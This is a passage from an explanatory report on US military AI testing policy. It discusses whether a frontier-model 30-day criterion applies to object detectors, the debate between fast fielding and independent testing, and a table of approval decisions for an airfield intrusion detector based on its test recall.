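The 30-day criterion appears in the strategy's passage on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems from commercial laboratories. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* also describes it as a criterion for frontier models. The passage doesn't mention object detectors. A detector that a company has built for an army usually has no public release, so the 30 days, which start at that release, would never begin. Citing the criterion as a deadline for approving the airfield software would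 therefore be wrong.

One exception is a general-purpose model that can find objects in pictures, which an army could use as a detector. Its public release would bring it within the 30-day criterion, but Manual 5000.101 expressly excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. The newest kind of detector could therefore have the shortest timetable and the least specific test rules. The parent policy, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers acquired systems more generally but doesn't provide AI-specific procedures for such a model.

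Other parts of the strategy affect ordinary detectors more directly. The Department of War lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to rapid fielding, and sets up a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The manual and the directive are department policy, so the board might be able to waive parts of them, but it couldn't waive testing required by statute.

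### The dispute over speed

Supporters of faster fielding argue that delay also causes harm, because drones continue to attack an army's bases while it tests a detector. The threat also changes, so a detector that passes a year-long test may find last year's drones well but miss newer ones. In its strategy, the Department of War argues that the risks of moving too slowly now outweigh those of imperfect alignment, and calls for feedback from operators within days instead of years.

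The same reasoning led to new orders on counter-drone weapons in autumn 2026. A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force argued that slow bureaucracy is unacceptable when the threat changes so quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected version, issued in November, aims to reform the department's long approval processes for buying and fielding such weapons, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

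The best evidence for this side is that Project Maven's performance in Ukraine partly recovered after retraining on images from the war. Testers at home could hardly have collected those images beforehand.

Those who want independent testing first can point to the same project, because the early software in Somalia was so poor that analysts stopped using it. They can also cite the National Academies, which in 2023 treated unfamiliar conditions in service as a certainty and called for renewed testing as models change. Learning from use can also leave missed detections unreported, because operators notice false alarms but get no alert when the detector misses a person. Under the new strategy, usage is one measure of success, but people can use a detector heavily even if it misses half the intruders.

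A calculation shows where the two sides differ. Suppose ten drones approach a base each month and human observers spot five. A detector that works as well as in its test would raise this to eight, so delaying its use for three months of testing would mean nine fewer detections. But if the detector finds only three drones a month at this base, and the commander has already sent the observers away, three months of early use would mean six fewer detections. If the observers stay, early use would do little harm beyond distracting them with false alarms.

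The case for fielding a detector quickly is strongest when the detector adds to existing protection, a mistake does limited harm and someone measures the misses. It is much weaker when the detector replaces people or helps to select human targets. Some decisions also don't need months of testing, since a sequential test can reject a poor detector after a few crossings.

The two sides agree more than their language suggests. The National Academies thought that a strict sequence of developmental and then operational tests didn't suit AI, and the GAO wants testers involved earlier. Both positions are compatible with field trials. The harder disagreement is over who can stop a deployment when the results are bad. A developer or a programme manager with a deadline has a reason to interpret poor results generously, so someone without that incentive should make the decision.

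Directive 3000.09 defines fielding as making a weapon available for operational use, rather than for testing, exercises or experiments, however it is bought. A weapon that soldiers rely on in a real operation has, for practical purposes, been fielded, even if it is called a prototype.

### What the airfield result could support

With a recall of 96%, give or take about 4 points, and almost no evidence on false alarms, the airfield test could lead a cautious approving official to decide as follows:

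| Proposed use | Decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra alerts for guards at the same airfield, who keep their patrols | temporary approval, after a false-alarm test | the test covers this place, and the guards limit the harm from misses |
| Replacing patrols at the airfield | refuse | no test of intruders trying to hide, and no false-alarm rate |
| Recording detections in the new region without alerting anyone | approve as a trial | it collects the missing evidence |
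| Alerts that guards in the new region rely on | refuse for now | no local recordings, and no people in local dress |
| Marking people for attack anywhere | refuse | the software can't tell a fighter from a civilian |

The recall figure doesn't support the second row either. Its margin of error extends down to about 92%, below the 95% that the US standard for electronic security systems requires, and it is based on single frames rather than attempted intrusions.

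For the first row, the approval should state its limits in writing:

- this airfield, with the camera positions used in the test
- the season, light and distances in the recordings
- people in green uniforms or high-visibility vests, with no claim about anyone else
- one version of the model and one confidence threshold
- an end date, and an earlier end if any of these conditions changes

The third limit is a problem because intruders won't restrict themselves to the listed clothing. Guards can still use the alerts as an extra aid, but they shouldn't assume that nobody is there when the software gives no alert.

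If the buyer later connected the detector to a weapon, this approval would lapse. The buyer would need a legal review and tests of the whole weapon, and also senior reviews if the weapon could select and attack people without an operator choosing them. A waiver for urgent need could remove the senior reviews, but the buyer would still lack the recordings from the town.
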